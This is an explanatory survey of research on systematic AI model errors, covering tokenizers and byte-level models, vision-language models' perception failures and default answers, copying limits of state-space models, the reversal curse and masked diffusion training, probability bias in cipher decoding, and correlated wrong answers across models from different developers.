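It is harder to show that extra tokens make a model less accurate, because languages that need more tokens also tend to have little training text. Rust and colleagues (2021), in *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?*, separated the two effects by giving an existing multilingual model a new tokenizer made for a single language. Performance improved on almost every task and language. This shows that the tokenizer can affect accuracy, but the model was a version of BERT, a small network for analysing text, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy today's chatbots lose.

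### Models that read bytes

A more radical remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary and have the model read text directly as bytes, the units in which computers store it. There are only 256 possible bytes, so there are no rare tokens that go untrained, and "no" followed by "body" is the same sequence of bytes as "nobody".

The main obstacle to processing bytes directly is the extra computation. An English token covers about four bytes on average, so a transformer that treats each byte as a separate position has about four times as many positions and 16 times as many pairs to compare in attention. Two recent designs reduce this computation by grouping the bytes inside the network.

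Pagnoni and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, use a small model to predict each next byte and start a new group wherever that prediction is uncertain. With p(v) as the predicted probability of byte v, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

and a new group begins when H exceeds a fixed threshold. Uncertainty is usually highest at the start of a word and low near its end, so predictable endings join the bytes before them. A light network condenses each group into one vector, a large transformer processes the groups, and another light network turns the result back into bytes. Whether a group ends at a given byte depends only on earlier bytes, so cutting a prompt short does not change how the model groups the part that remains.

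On CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and letter editing, an 8-billion-parameter version of the byte model scored more than 25 percentage points higher than a token-based model trained on the same data, and it got 99.9% on both spelling tasks. It also handled misspelled and oddly capitalised text better. The gains were much smaller for inserting a letter or swapping two letters, and both models failed at those tasks most of the time. The token-based model was better at inserting and deleting whole words.

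So reading bytes nearly eliminates spelling errors, but a model that can spell a word may still be unable to edit it. CUTE has no letter-counting task, so it doesn't show how many letter-counting errors would remain. The models compared also differed in architecture, not just encoding, though the ByT5 experiments with image generators support the same conclusion.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns where to divide text during its main training. It compares the vectors at neighbouring positions and tends to start a new chunk where they differ. A version with two levels of chunks matched a token-based transformer twice its size. Its advantage was larger in Chinese and computer code, where ordinary tokenizers work less well than in English.

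Byte sequences are also longer for some languages than for others. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, "hello" takes 5 bytes, the Russian "привет" 12 and the Hindi "नमस्ते" 18. Petrov and colleagues found that the lengths of byte- and character-level encodings still differed more than fourfold between some pairs of languages. Grouping bytes can shorten these sequences before they reach the large transformer, but the light networks still process every byte.

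Pagnoni and colleagues estimate that larger groups could cut the computation needed to run a model by up to half, with a small loss in quality. They caution that their model may run more slowly than that estimate suggests, because existing software is tuned for models that use tokens.

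## Why do models that read images miss what people see at once?

A language model receives text as tokens that hide the letters, and it receives pictures in pieces too. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. In 2024, leading vision-language models often could not tell how many times two lines crossed. In 2025, when researchers showed these models a dog with five legs and asked how many legs it had, the models nearly always answered "four". The two main explanations for such mistakes are that the detail is lost before it reaches the language model, or that it arrives but a default answer overrides it.

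### How a picture reaches the language model

Most vision-language models combine a *vision encoder*, which turns the picture into vectors, with a language model, which processes those vectors together with the question. The encoder starts by cutting the picture into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, for example, a picture of 384 × 384 pixels becomes a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values, so it starts as a list x of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies this list by a grid of learned weights E and adds a code p for the patch's position:

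h_i = E · x_i + p_i

The patches then pass through a transformer, where each can draw on all the others through attention. The vector for a patch of brown fur can in this way come to reflect that the fur belongs to a dog's leg. A small network, the *projection layer*, converts each finished vector z to the format of the language model's token vectors. In the simplest case this takes one more multiplication:

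e_i = W · z_i

The language model receives the converted vectors in a row, along with the tokens of the question.

Detail can get lost at several points. CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI, learned by matching pictures with their captions. Captions name the things in a picture but rarely mention the gap between two circles, so training hardly rewards the encoder for recording it. Developers also limit the number of vectors to save computation. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-4o's high-resolution setting used 170 tokens for each tile of 512 × 512 pixels, or about one token for every square 39 pixels wide. Finally, the encoder usually finishes processing the image before the model uses the question, a design called *late fusion*, so it can't examine the gap more closely when the question is about it.

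### Lines, circles and grids

To test low-level vision separately from knowledge, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models of 2024 about simple shapes they had drawn. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Guessing | Average of the four | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0–2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
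| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles (5–9) | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5–9) | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares (2–5) | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

They expected people to score 100%, which seems reasonable for most of these tasks.

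The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% once the circles no longer overlapped. It could evidently understand the question and count to nine, so it must have struggled to separate overlapping shapes. An encoder that blurred fine detail would be expected to cause this kind of error.

Other errors look more like default answers. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but three of them almost always failed with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, presumably because the picture resembled the Olympic rings. The other models also answered "five" much more often for circles than for pentagons. Moving the circles apart did not reliably help Gemini, which is consistent with the familiar logo, rather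 than the overlap, causing its errors.

The grid results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o was right about 26% of empty grids but 53% of grids with a word in every cell. Tables with text are more common in training data than empty ones, and the words also make neighbouring cells easier to tell apart, so either could explain the difference.

### Reading the answer out of the encoder

If the encoder loses a detail, the later parts of the model can't recover it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether the encoder keeps the detail in two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion. They averaged the encoder's patch vectors for each picture and trained a probe to answer the question from that average alone.

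The probes were at least 99.4% accurate at telling whether two circles touched and how many times two lines crossed. They did equally well on the vectors from the projection layer. The complete models scored 73% and 84% on the circles but only 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing would give 33%. So the information reached the language model, which often failed to turn it into the right answer.

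This result also weakens the researchers' suggestion that late fusion causes the errors with circles because the encoder processes the image without access to the question. In the models they probed, the encoder recorded the gap even without that access.

Comparing two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision supports the same conclusion. Both use the same type of encoder, but the version with a 72-billion-parameter language model was much better at naming circled letters than the one with half a billion. A limit in the encoder alone would have affected both equally.

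The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they trained on thousands of pictures of exactly the kind in the test, while the complete models had no such practice. Part of the difference in performance may therefore come from a lack of training on these questions. Two circles on a white background are also an easy case, and an encoder that records the space between them perfectly could still fail to record a hundred small objects in a photograph.

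### Dogs with five legs

A better way to detect default answers is to alter something familiar so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, did this with animals, logos, flags and other well-known subjects. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, and people checked that the extra leg was clearly visible. They then asked models a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?"

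Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17%.

| Subject | Typical change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column too many or too few | 2.3% |
| Logos of cars and shoes | a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.1% |
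| Flags | one star or stripe too many or too few | 9.3% |
| Grids with a regular pattern | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | the true answer reversed | 50.9% |

The illusion questions inflate the average. They were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%, and half of their pictures were unaltered. Without these questions, the average is 11.4%.

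The mistakes were also the kind that defaults would produce. Across the test, 76% of answers matched the familiar fact, and for animals 94% of the wrong answers were the normal number of legs. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. The patterned grids show that a default need not come from training data. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, yet 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

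They also trained a probe on vision encoders' output for the animal pictures, and it gave the right number of legs 95% of the time. The encoder is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for counting legs.

Another experiment removed the background, leaving little besides the legs, the logo or the relevant part of the pattern. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of default answers fell from 76% to 35%. This is good evidence that recognising the subject triggers the default answer. But default answers fell by 41 points while correct ones rose by only 21, so about half of the answers that stopped being defaults were wrong in another way. The models evidently also have trouble counting or seeing the parts.

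The size of the altered part probably matters too. The models answered correctly for 18% of altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of altered car logos, which are much smaller in the picture. An encoder might fail to capture a fifth ring on a distant Audi, and the probe on legs does not rule that out.

People make mistakes at this too. When Vo and colleagues limited the time people had, accuracy ranged from about 45% to 96%, though people counted animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

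The later models GPT-5 and Grok-4, released in mid-2025, made the same errors. It barely helped to tell models to check their answers or rely only on the image, or to show o4-mini examples of animals with extra legs. Tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's score only from 23% to 25%, because it used them on just 30% of the questions. Training helped more. Molmo and Moondream, two open models trained specifically to count, averaged 36% and gave default answers less than half as often.

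Image generators also default to the familiar version. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

### Reading clocks

Analogue clocks could reveal default answers in the same way. A model that learned from advertisements might read any clock as 10:10, the time image generators tend to draw.

In Cazzaniga's study of generated clocks, AI models read the dials. When the image generators had a drawing to follow, most readings matched the requested times and very few were 10:10. This is some indirect evidence that the reading models don't have a strong 10:10 default, though they could still share a mistake, such as confusing the hour hand with the minute hand. A proper test of their accuracy would use dials that a program drew at known times, with 10:10 no more common than any other time.

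### What models miss in late 2026

Most of the mistakes models still make on the elementary problems in *Humanity's First Exam* are on visual questions. Two other benchmarks from 2026 show in more detail what goes wrong.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about images. A question was included only if three people answered it correctly within 60 seconds. A model passed a question if at least one of its three tries was right.

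| Ability | Lowest of eight models | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4.6% | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| Recognising text content | 16.8% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| Recognising contours | 18.0% | 54.1% | 68.9% |
| Recognising mirror images | 39.1% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 27.9% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| All questions | 24.0% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

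These scores don't show everyday error rates, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every score, and allowed three tries, which raises them. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Counting was by far the weakest ability on average, and in an earlier run all eight models failed 62% of the counting questions on every try.

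But some of those questions take more than a glance. In one, the answer is 106 rings of a certain colour, which leaves a person little more than half a second per ring. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries, and answers from the other three models shown for this question ranged from 16 to 171. In their written reasoning, the models went through the picture region by region using coordinates, but their totals were wrong and changed from run to run. With no obvious default number among them, the answers look more like a failure to keep track of many similar objects, which image generators also have when they draw crowds.

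Models still give default answers, too. When shown a picture of a speech bubble with the misspelled word "cirto", GPT-6 Astra, Qwen-3.8-Max, Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Seed-Evolving each read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. Su and colleagues caution that such examples do not show how common the problem is. Wrong answers in their test could also come from misreading the task, faulty reasoning or errors by the AI model that graded the responses.

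*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space or who will be served next at a stall. People answered 93.1% correctly, compared with 53.6% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. Without the images, that model scored 6.6%, so guessing explains few of its correct answers.

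They then sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | 21% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 20% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12% |
| Misjudged which way something faces | 12% |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9% |
| Misjudged motion or the order of events | 8% |
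| Misjudged something hidden from its visible traces | 7% |
| Misjudged intentions, feelings or relationships | 4% |
| Faulty reasoning from correct facts | 5% |

Guo and colleagues class 53% of the failures as perceptual, meaning that the model misjudged the identity, size, direction or alignment of something visible. Another 41% concern things the scene only implies, including the missed clues. For still images alone, 66% of failures are perceptual.

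These shares depend on the judgement of another AI model, Claude Opus 5, which assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, apparently without the image. It could identify that an answer was wrong about a person's direction, but not whether the encoder had failed to capture the direction or the language model had failed to use it. The 53% therefore describes the wrong answers more than it measures where in the network they arose. The benchmark also left out questions that a closer look at the image would settle, so it provides little evidence about lost detail.

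An experiment with tools is more informative about causes. The researchers let four models work on 388 of the questions inside coding programs, where they could crop, enlarge and inspect the images repeatedly. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, missed clues from 154 to 110, and misidentified objects from 181 to 147. Enlarging a flat picture does not add depth, and errors that mistook overlap for alignment hardly changed, from 102 to 101. In one such error, GPT-6 Astra answered that the "T" of a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down, although the stop sign was not directly beneath it.

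The tools therefore seem to correct some errors of attention, but the models also spent longer on each question. Two Claude models used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as before, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Spatial judgements where models beat people

These failures do not seem to come from a general inability to see where things are, because *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a spatial task on which models clearly do not do badly. Its questions describe a movement that has not happened, such as sliding a cup 15 centimetres to the left, and ask what the scene would then look like, for example whether the cup would be closer to the bowl or the plate, or whether it would hide something. One set of questions uses real pictures of robots' worktables, and the other uses computer-generated rooms.

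| | Real pictures | Simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| People | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4–89.9% | 54.6–60.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.3–88.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on simulated rooms | 59.6% | 76.3% |

The ranges cover low and maximum reasoning effort. On real pictures, GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category, including left and right, distance and depth. Its lead was largest on questions with a threshold in centimetres, which two participants found unnatural to judge from a picture.

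People had their own default, which was to answer as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer. On questions about which object would be closer to the camera, whenever they got a changed answer wrong, they gave the answer for the original picture.

The human figures come from only 12 volunteers in the researchers' lab, and the people and models answered different selections of questions. The robot videos are public, so the models may have trained on them. That could have contributed to the models' drop of about 30 points from real to simulated scenes, but people also scored 13 points lower on the simulated scenes, mostly because of the same questions about distances. Liu and colleagues therefore think the simulated scenes are harder to judge.

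Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with a general defect in vision. GPT-6 Astra can judge distances and directions on a table better than the volunteers, yet it fails most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. One likely reason is that *FlowBench* marks the relevant objects with coloured dots and asks about only a few at a time. The model doesn't have to find the decisive clue or keep track of a hundred similar things, two tasks that cause many failures elsewhere.

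Training also makes a large difference. After training on 420,000 questions about simulated rooms, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 29 points on other simulated rooms and by 17 points on real pictures, which it had not been trained on. Its architecture stayed the same, so its earlier training must have caused much of its original weakness.

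## Which errors change when the architecture or the training objective is replaced?

Researchers can keep the training data the same, replace the network or the training objective, and compare the results. Few of these comparisons change only one thing, but there are good ones for two errors: failing to copy a long text and failing to recall a fact in reverse order.

### Copying with a fixed-size memory

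A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. A *state-space model*, such as Mamba, saves memory by keeping a single state S of fixed size, which it updates with each new token x:

S_i = u(S_{i−1}, x_i)

next token = r(S_i)

Here u and r are functions that the model learns. Anything it will need later has to fit into S.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that such a model must fail to copy long enough strings. Once it has read a string, its output depends only on its state, so each state leads to one output. A model with N possible states can therefore reproduce at most N different strings. An alphabet of D symbols allows D^L strings of length L, so on random strings

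error rate ≥ 1 − N / D^L

A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so copying 300 of them takes a state of about 1,410 bits. Real states are often much larger. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 6,800 random letters, so the proof alone doesn't predict failure on short texts.

A transformer can copy a string without holding all of it in one state. To choose the next token, it finds where the last n tokens it wrote occur in the original and repeats the token that followed them. This fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the string. If the string has L tokens, each drawn at random from D possible tokens, the chance of that is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters and n = 5, it is under 0.8%.

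Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best model with a fixed-size state. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters. It differed from the others only in its *position encoding*, which is how the network accounts for token positions.

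This transformer had its own error, a drop in accuracy when a string contained the same sequence of five or more letters twice. One would expect this if it copied by looking up recent letters.

The best evidence that memory is the problem comes from a lookup task. The models read a string, then a short sequence taken from it, and had to write what followed that sequence in the string. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the short sequence came before the string, Mamba made no such errors and beat some of the transformers. It could then ignore everything that didn't match, so it had much less to store.

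The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Although Mamba was slightly better at predicting text, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion) at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The largest Mamba also failed every time to copy 300-token texts with shuffled words.

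The larger Mamba models had states large enough to hold these texts, so the limit in the proof can't have caused the failures. The models probably didn't learn to store an exact copy during training. The architecture still seems to be responsible, because it makes copying hard to learn even for texts much shorter than the state could hold.

### Combining both kinds of memory

Replacing attention with a running state can also remove errors. Jelassi and colleagues cite tests in which transformers failed to track a single changing value through unfamiliar sequences, while an older kind of network with a fixed-size state tracked it easily.

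Several recent models therefore combine attention with a running state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes the main designs. Qwen3.5 has three layers with a running state for every attention layer, while Falcon-H1 runs attention and a running state side by side in each block.

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer are enough for a task called selective copying. In this task, the model must copy an earlier token, and a number in the text specifies how many positions back that token is. The Mamba layer carries the latest number forward, and the attention layer fetches the token at that distance. Attention only needs to reach back as far as the largest number, not across the whole text.

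*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task that a hybrid of attention and a running state can solve, but that neither can solve in general by itself. The task resembles following a ball under shuffled cups and then reading a label at its final position. A running state can follow the shuffling but cannot store an unlimited number of labels. Attention can look up the label, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long shuffling.

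These proofs show only what a hybrid could learn. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tests which memory trained hybrids use by having them read a text, then erasing one of the two memories before they continue with the question. It concludes that the model cannot look up particular items in the running state. Hybrids therefore seem to avoid the copying error by using attention for exact recall. *Priming* (2026) notes that models without attention still do worse at recalling distant information.

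### Facts learned in only one direction

A language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training models on facts about invented celebrities, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. Thirty facts were written with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases.

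After training on sentences that each linked a name to a description, the largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7% of questions correctly when the description came first in both the training sentence and the question. When the name came first in both, it scored 50.0%, partly because an exact description is harder to reproduce than a name. When the question reversed the training order, it scored 0.1% on facts learned with the description first and 0.0% on facts learned with the name first. For the facts learned with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Neither training on other facts in both orders nor changing the model's size helped. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling it from the weights.

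Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This is weaker evidence, because the reverse test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training text contained each order.

Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation for reversal failures. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but doesn't directly raise the probability of A after B. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out the alternative explanation that models don't understand inverse relations. They trained GPT-2-style networks on invented families. When the training data stated a relationship only as "A is the father of B", a suitably trained network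 could answer "Who is the son of A?" over 95% of the time. That question requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but it mentions A first. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question mentioned B first.

### Filling in hidden words

A *masked* language model learns to restore hidden tokens from the text on both sides of them. The best-known large example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. For each training text, they chose a random share t between 0 and 1 and hid each token with probability t. The penalty was

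L = −(1/t) · Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

LLaDA generates text by starting with a row of hidden tokens, predicting them all, hiding the least certain predictions again and repeating. It is called a diffusion model because this process resembles removing noise from an image.

Nie and colleagues tested three models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, giving them one line from each pair and asking for the next or previous line.

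| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's gap between recalling the next line and the previous one is much smaller than Qwen2.5's, but mainly because LLaDA is much worse at the next line. It got only about 22 more previous lines right than Qwen2.5 did, which could be chance. The models also learned from different texts, Qwen2.5 from about eight times as many tokens. The result fits the idea that the training objective matters, but it is poor evidence that a masked model recalls more in reverse.

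In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) made a better comparison of training methods. They trained models on many facts in both directions, then tested the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one. Ordinary next-token training gave accuracies near 0%. The alternatives were masked training and a method that keeps next-token prediction but changes the text. Each example in that method shows the fact with a part hidden, such as "[hidden] is B", and then the full sentence, "A is B". The model is penalised only for its predictions in the full sentence.

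| Facts | Masked training | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method, but A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The masked models could also attend to later words, so masked training changed the architecture along with the objective. On the last two sets of facts, the two methods also used different pretrained models. The results in the middle column avoid this problem because they come from models that still predict the next token and attend only to earlier words. As with multiplication, changing the training text was enough to reduce the error.

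As the last column shows, the successful methods all make the model predict A from B, and a model that never has to do so cannot answer the reverse question. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the network's activity for a fact differed greatly from its activity for the reverse. They conclude that the network probably stores each direction separately rather than as one fact it can use both ways, but their tests would not detect every possible link between the two.

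### Objections to blaming the objective

Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is on its right. In the reverse question, B is on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that the objective alone doesn't explain why learning the first should help with the second. They attribute the transfer to the way attention works. In a masked model with one layer, B at position j adds this much to the score for A at position i:

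α_ij · Y_AB

Y_AB is the strength of the learned link from B to A. With common position encodings, the tokens' positions affect only the attention weight α_ij, not Y_AB. Training in one order therefore strengthens a link that the model can also use in the other order, as long as it still attends to B.

To test this, they trained small models on rows of 10 symbols in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, such as d before D. The models then had to find the lowercase letter when the capital came first. The masked model was right 43.1% of the time and an ordinary next-token model 0%. Changing only the masked model's position encoding lowered its accuracy to 11.5% or raised it to 99.8%. The lower figure came from an encoding that adds position to the token's own vector, so that Y depends on position too, and the higher one from ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores by distance.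 All three versions of the masked model were at least 98% accurate in the original order. The masked objective made reversal possible here, but how often it worked depended on the position encoding.

*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that masked models still have the reversal curse. The team trained LLaDA further on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B" and on one type of question about them.

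| Question | First name mentioned | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? (as in training) | A | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | A | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | B | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | B | 46.7% |

The second row complicates their conclusion because its question keeps the original order and changes only the wording, yet the model did no better on it than on the reversed questions. Much of the drop may come from training on a single type of question. Even so, LLaDA's 25–47% on reversed questions shows that masked training doesn't reliably solve the problem. He and colleagues also attribute the problem to the model restoring names piece by piece. Their remedy, which hides whole names and adds reversed examples, raised the two reversed scores by only 1 to 3 points.

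Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the reversal curse while keeping next-token prediction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, they trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. This greatly improved the models' recall of facts in reverse, but the training text then included the order that had been missing.

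Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but no reversed facts. A 1-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. For a simplified one-layer network, they prove that these sentences change which solution training reaches. The new solution has to link each name to itself, and the simplest way to do that also links B back to A. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. The result shows that next-token prediction does not make the reversal curse inevitable, though the model still got half of the questions wrong.

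### New errors in masked models

Masked models make a kind of error that ordinary language models avoid by writing one token at a time. Suppose a sentence could equally well continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that fills in both words in one step chooses each separately, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) traces this problem to early translation systems that wrote all their words at once. Image generators produce similar blends when their output falls between two training examples.

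Filling in one token at a time avoids these blends but loses the speed of parallel writing. The order in which tokens are filled in also affects which problems a model solves. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* cites a comparison in which LLaDA had up to 1,024 attempts at each programming problem in a set. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6% only when it started with the tokens it was most certain of.

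*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes scaling masked models beyond the size of the original LLaDA, to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the original LLaDA was weaker overall than Qwen2.5. A fair test of the objective at this scale would need a next-token model trained on the same text with the same amount of computation.

### When the right answer is improbable

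*Embers of Autoregression* tests whether a model's tendency to produce likely text causes errors, using pairs of problems that require the same procedure but have more or less probable answers. In one task, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of high-probability sentences and only 13% of low-probability ones.

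One test sentence includes the word "gunaxvat", which becomes "thanking" when each letter moves back 13 places. The more probable "thinking" would have been "guvaxvat", which differs by one letter. A model that is unsure of that letter can improve its guess by considering which word is more common:

P(word | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | word) · P(word)

Suppose the model is 90% sure from the cipher alone that the word is "thanking" rather than "thinking", but "thinking" is 20 times as probable in that sentence. The odds in favour of "thinking" are then 20 × 0.1 to 0.9, which is a probability of about 69%. Weighing the context this way is sensible when predicting text but not when decoding it. The bias disappears if the model can read the letter with certainty.

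GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. Some of its answers turned into familiar sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do". Others contained words about ciphers, such as "decryption" where the message said "decision". Overall word frequency can't explain that mistake, because "decryption" is the rarer word. But it is more probable in a prompt about decoding, so the instructions may have influenced the answer. The models also did worse with shifts that are rarer in ordinary text, even though the procedure is the same for every shift, which suggests that the training data is another cause.

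The studies of copying and reversal replaced part of the model, but the cipher study compared different answers from the same models. It therefore cannot show whether the bias towards probable text comes from the training objective or from data that make some sentences much more probable than others. A masked model might well have the same bias, because its training objective also favours probable tokens. Giving the cipher test to a masked model and a next-token model trained on the same text would show whether the direction of prediction matters.

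Writing out its steps lets the model work out each letter before it answers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on words from five levels of probability and all 25 possible letter shifts. Its accuracy was zero for most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them.

OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the same tasks but was still more accurate when the right answer was probable. This bias appeared in ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping the positions of words and reversing lists. o1's training probably also included next-token prediction, so the result does not show that the bias would survive without it. The model is also two years old, and the size of the effect could be quite different in the reasoning models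 of late 2026.

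## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong answer about two to three times as often as they would by chance. Faulty or misleading questions account for some of this agreement, but probably not all of it. Each developer's models also have distinct habits, and software can use a text's wording to identify which model wrote it.

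### Agreement when both are wrong

Two models can miss the same question and still give different answers. Researchers therefore often measure *agreement when wrong*, the share of questions missed by both models on which they choose the same wrong option. The small example below has four options per question.

| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | C | C |
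| 3 | D | D | A |
| 4 | C | A | A |
| 5 | B | D | C |

Both models miss questions 2, 4 and 5, and they choose the same wrong option on two of the three, so their agreement when wrong is 67%. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. With k options per question, the expected agreement by chance is 1/(k − 1).

Including questions that both models get right would distort a comparison of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right.

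In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Chance level | Average agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

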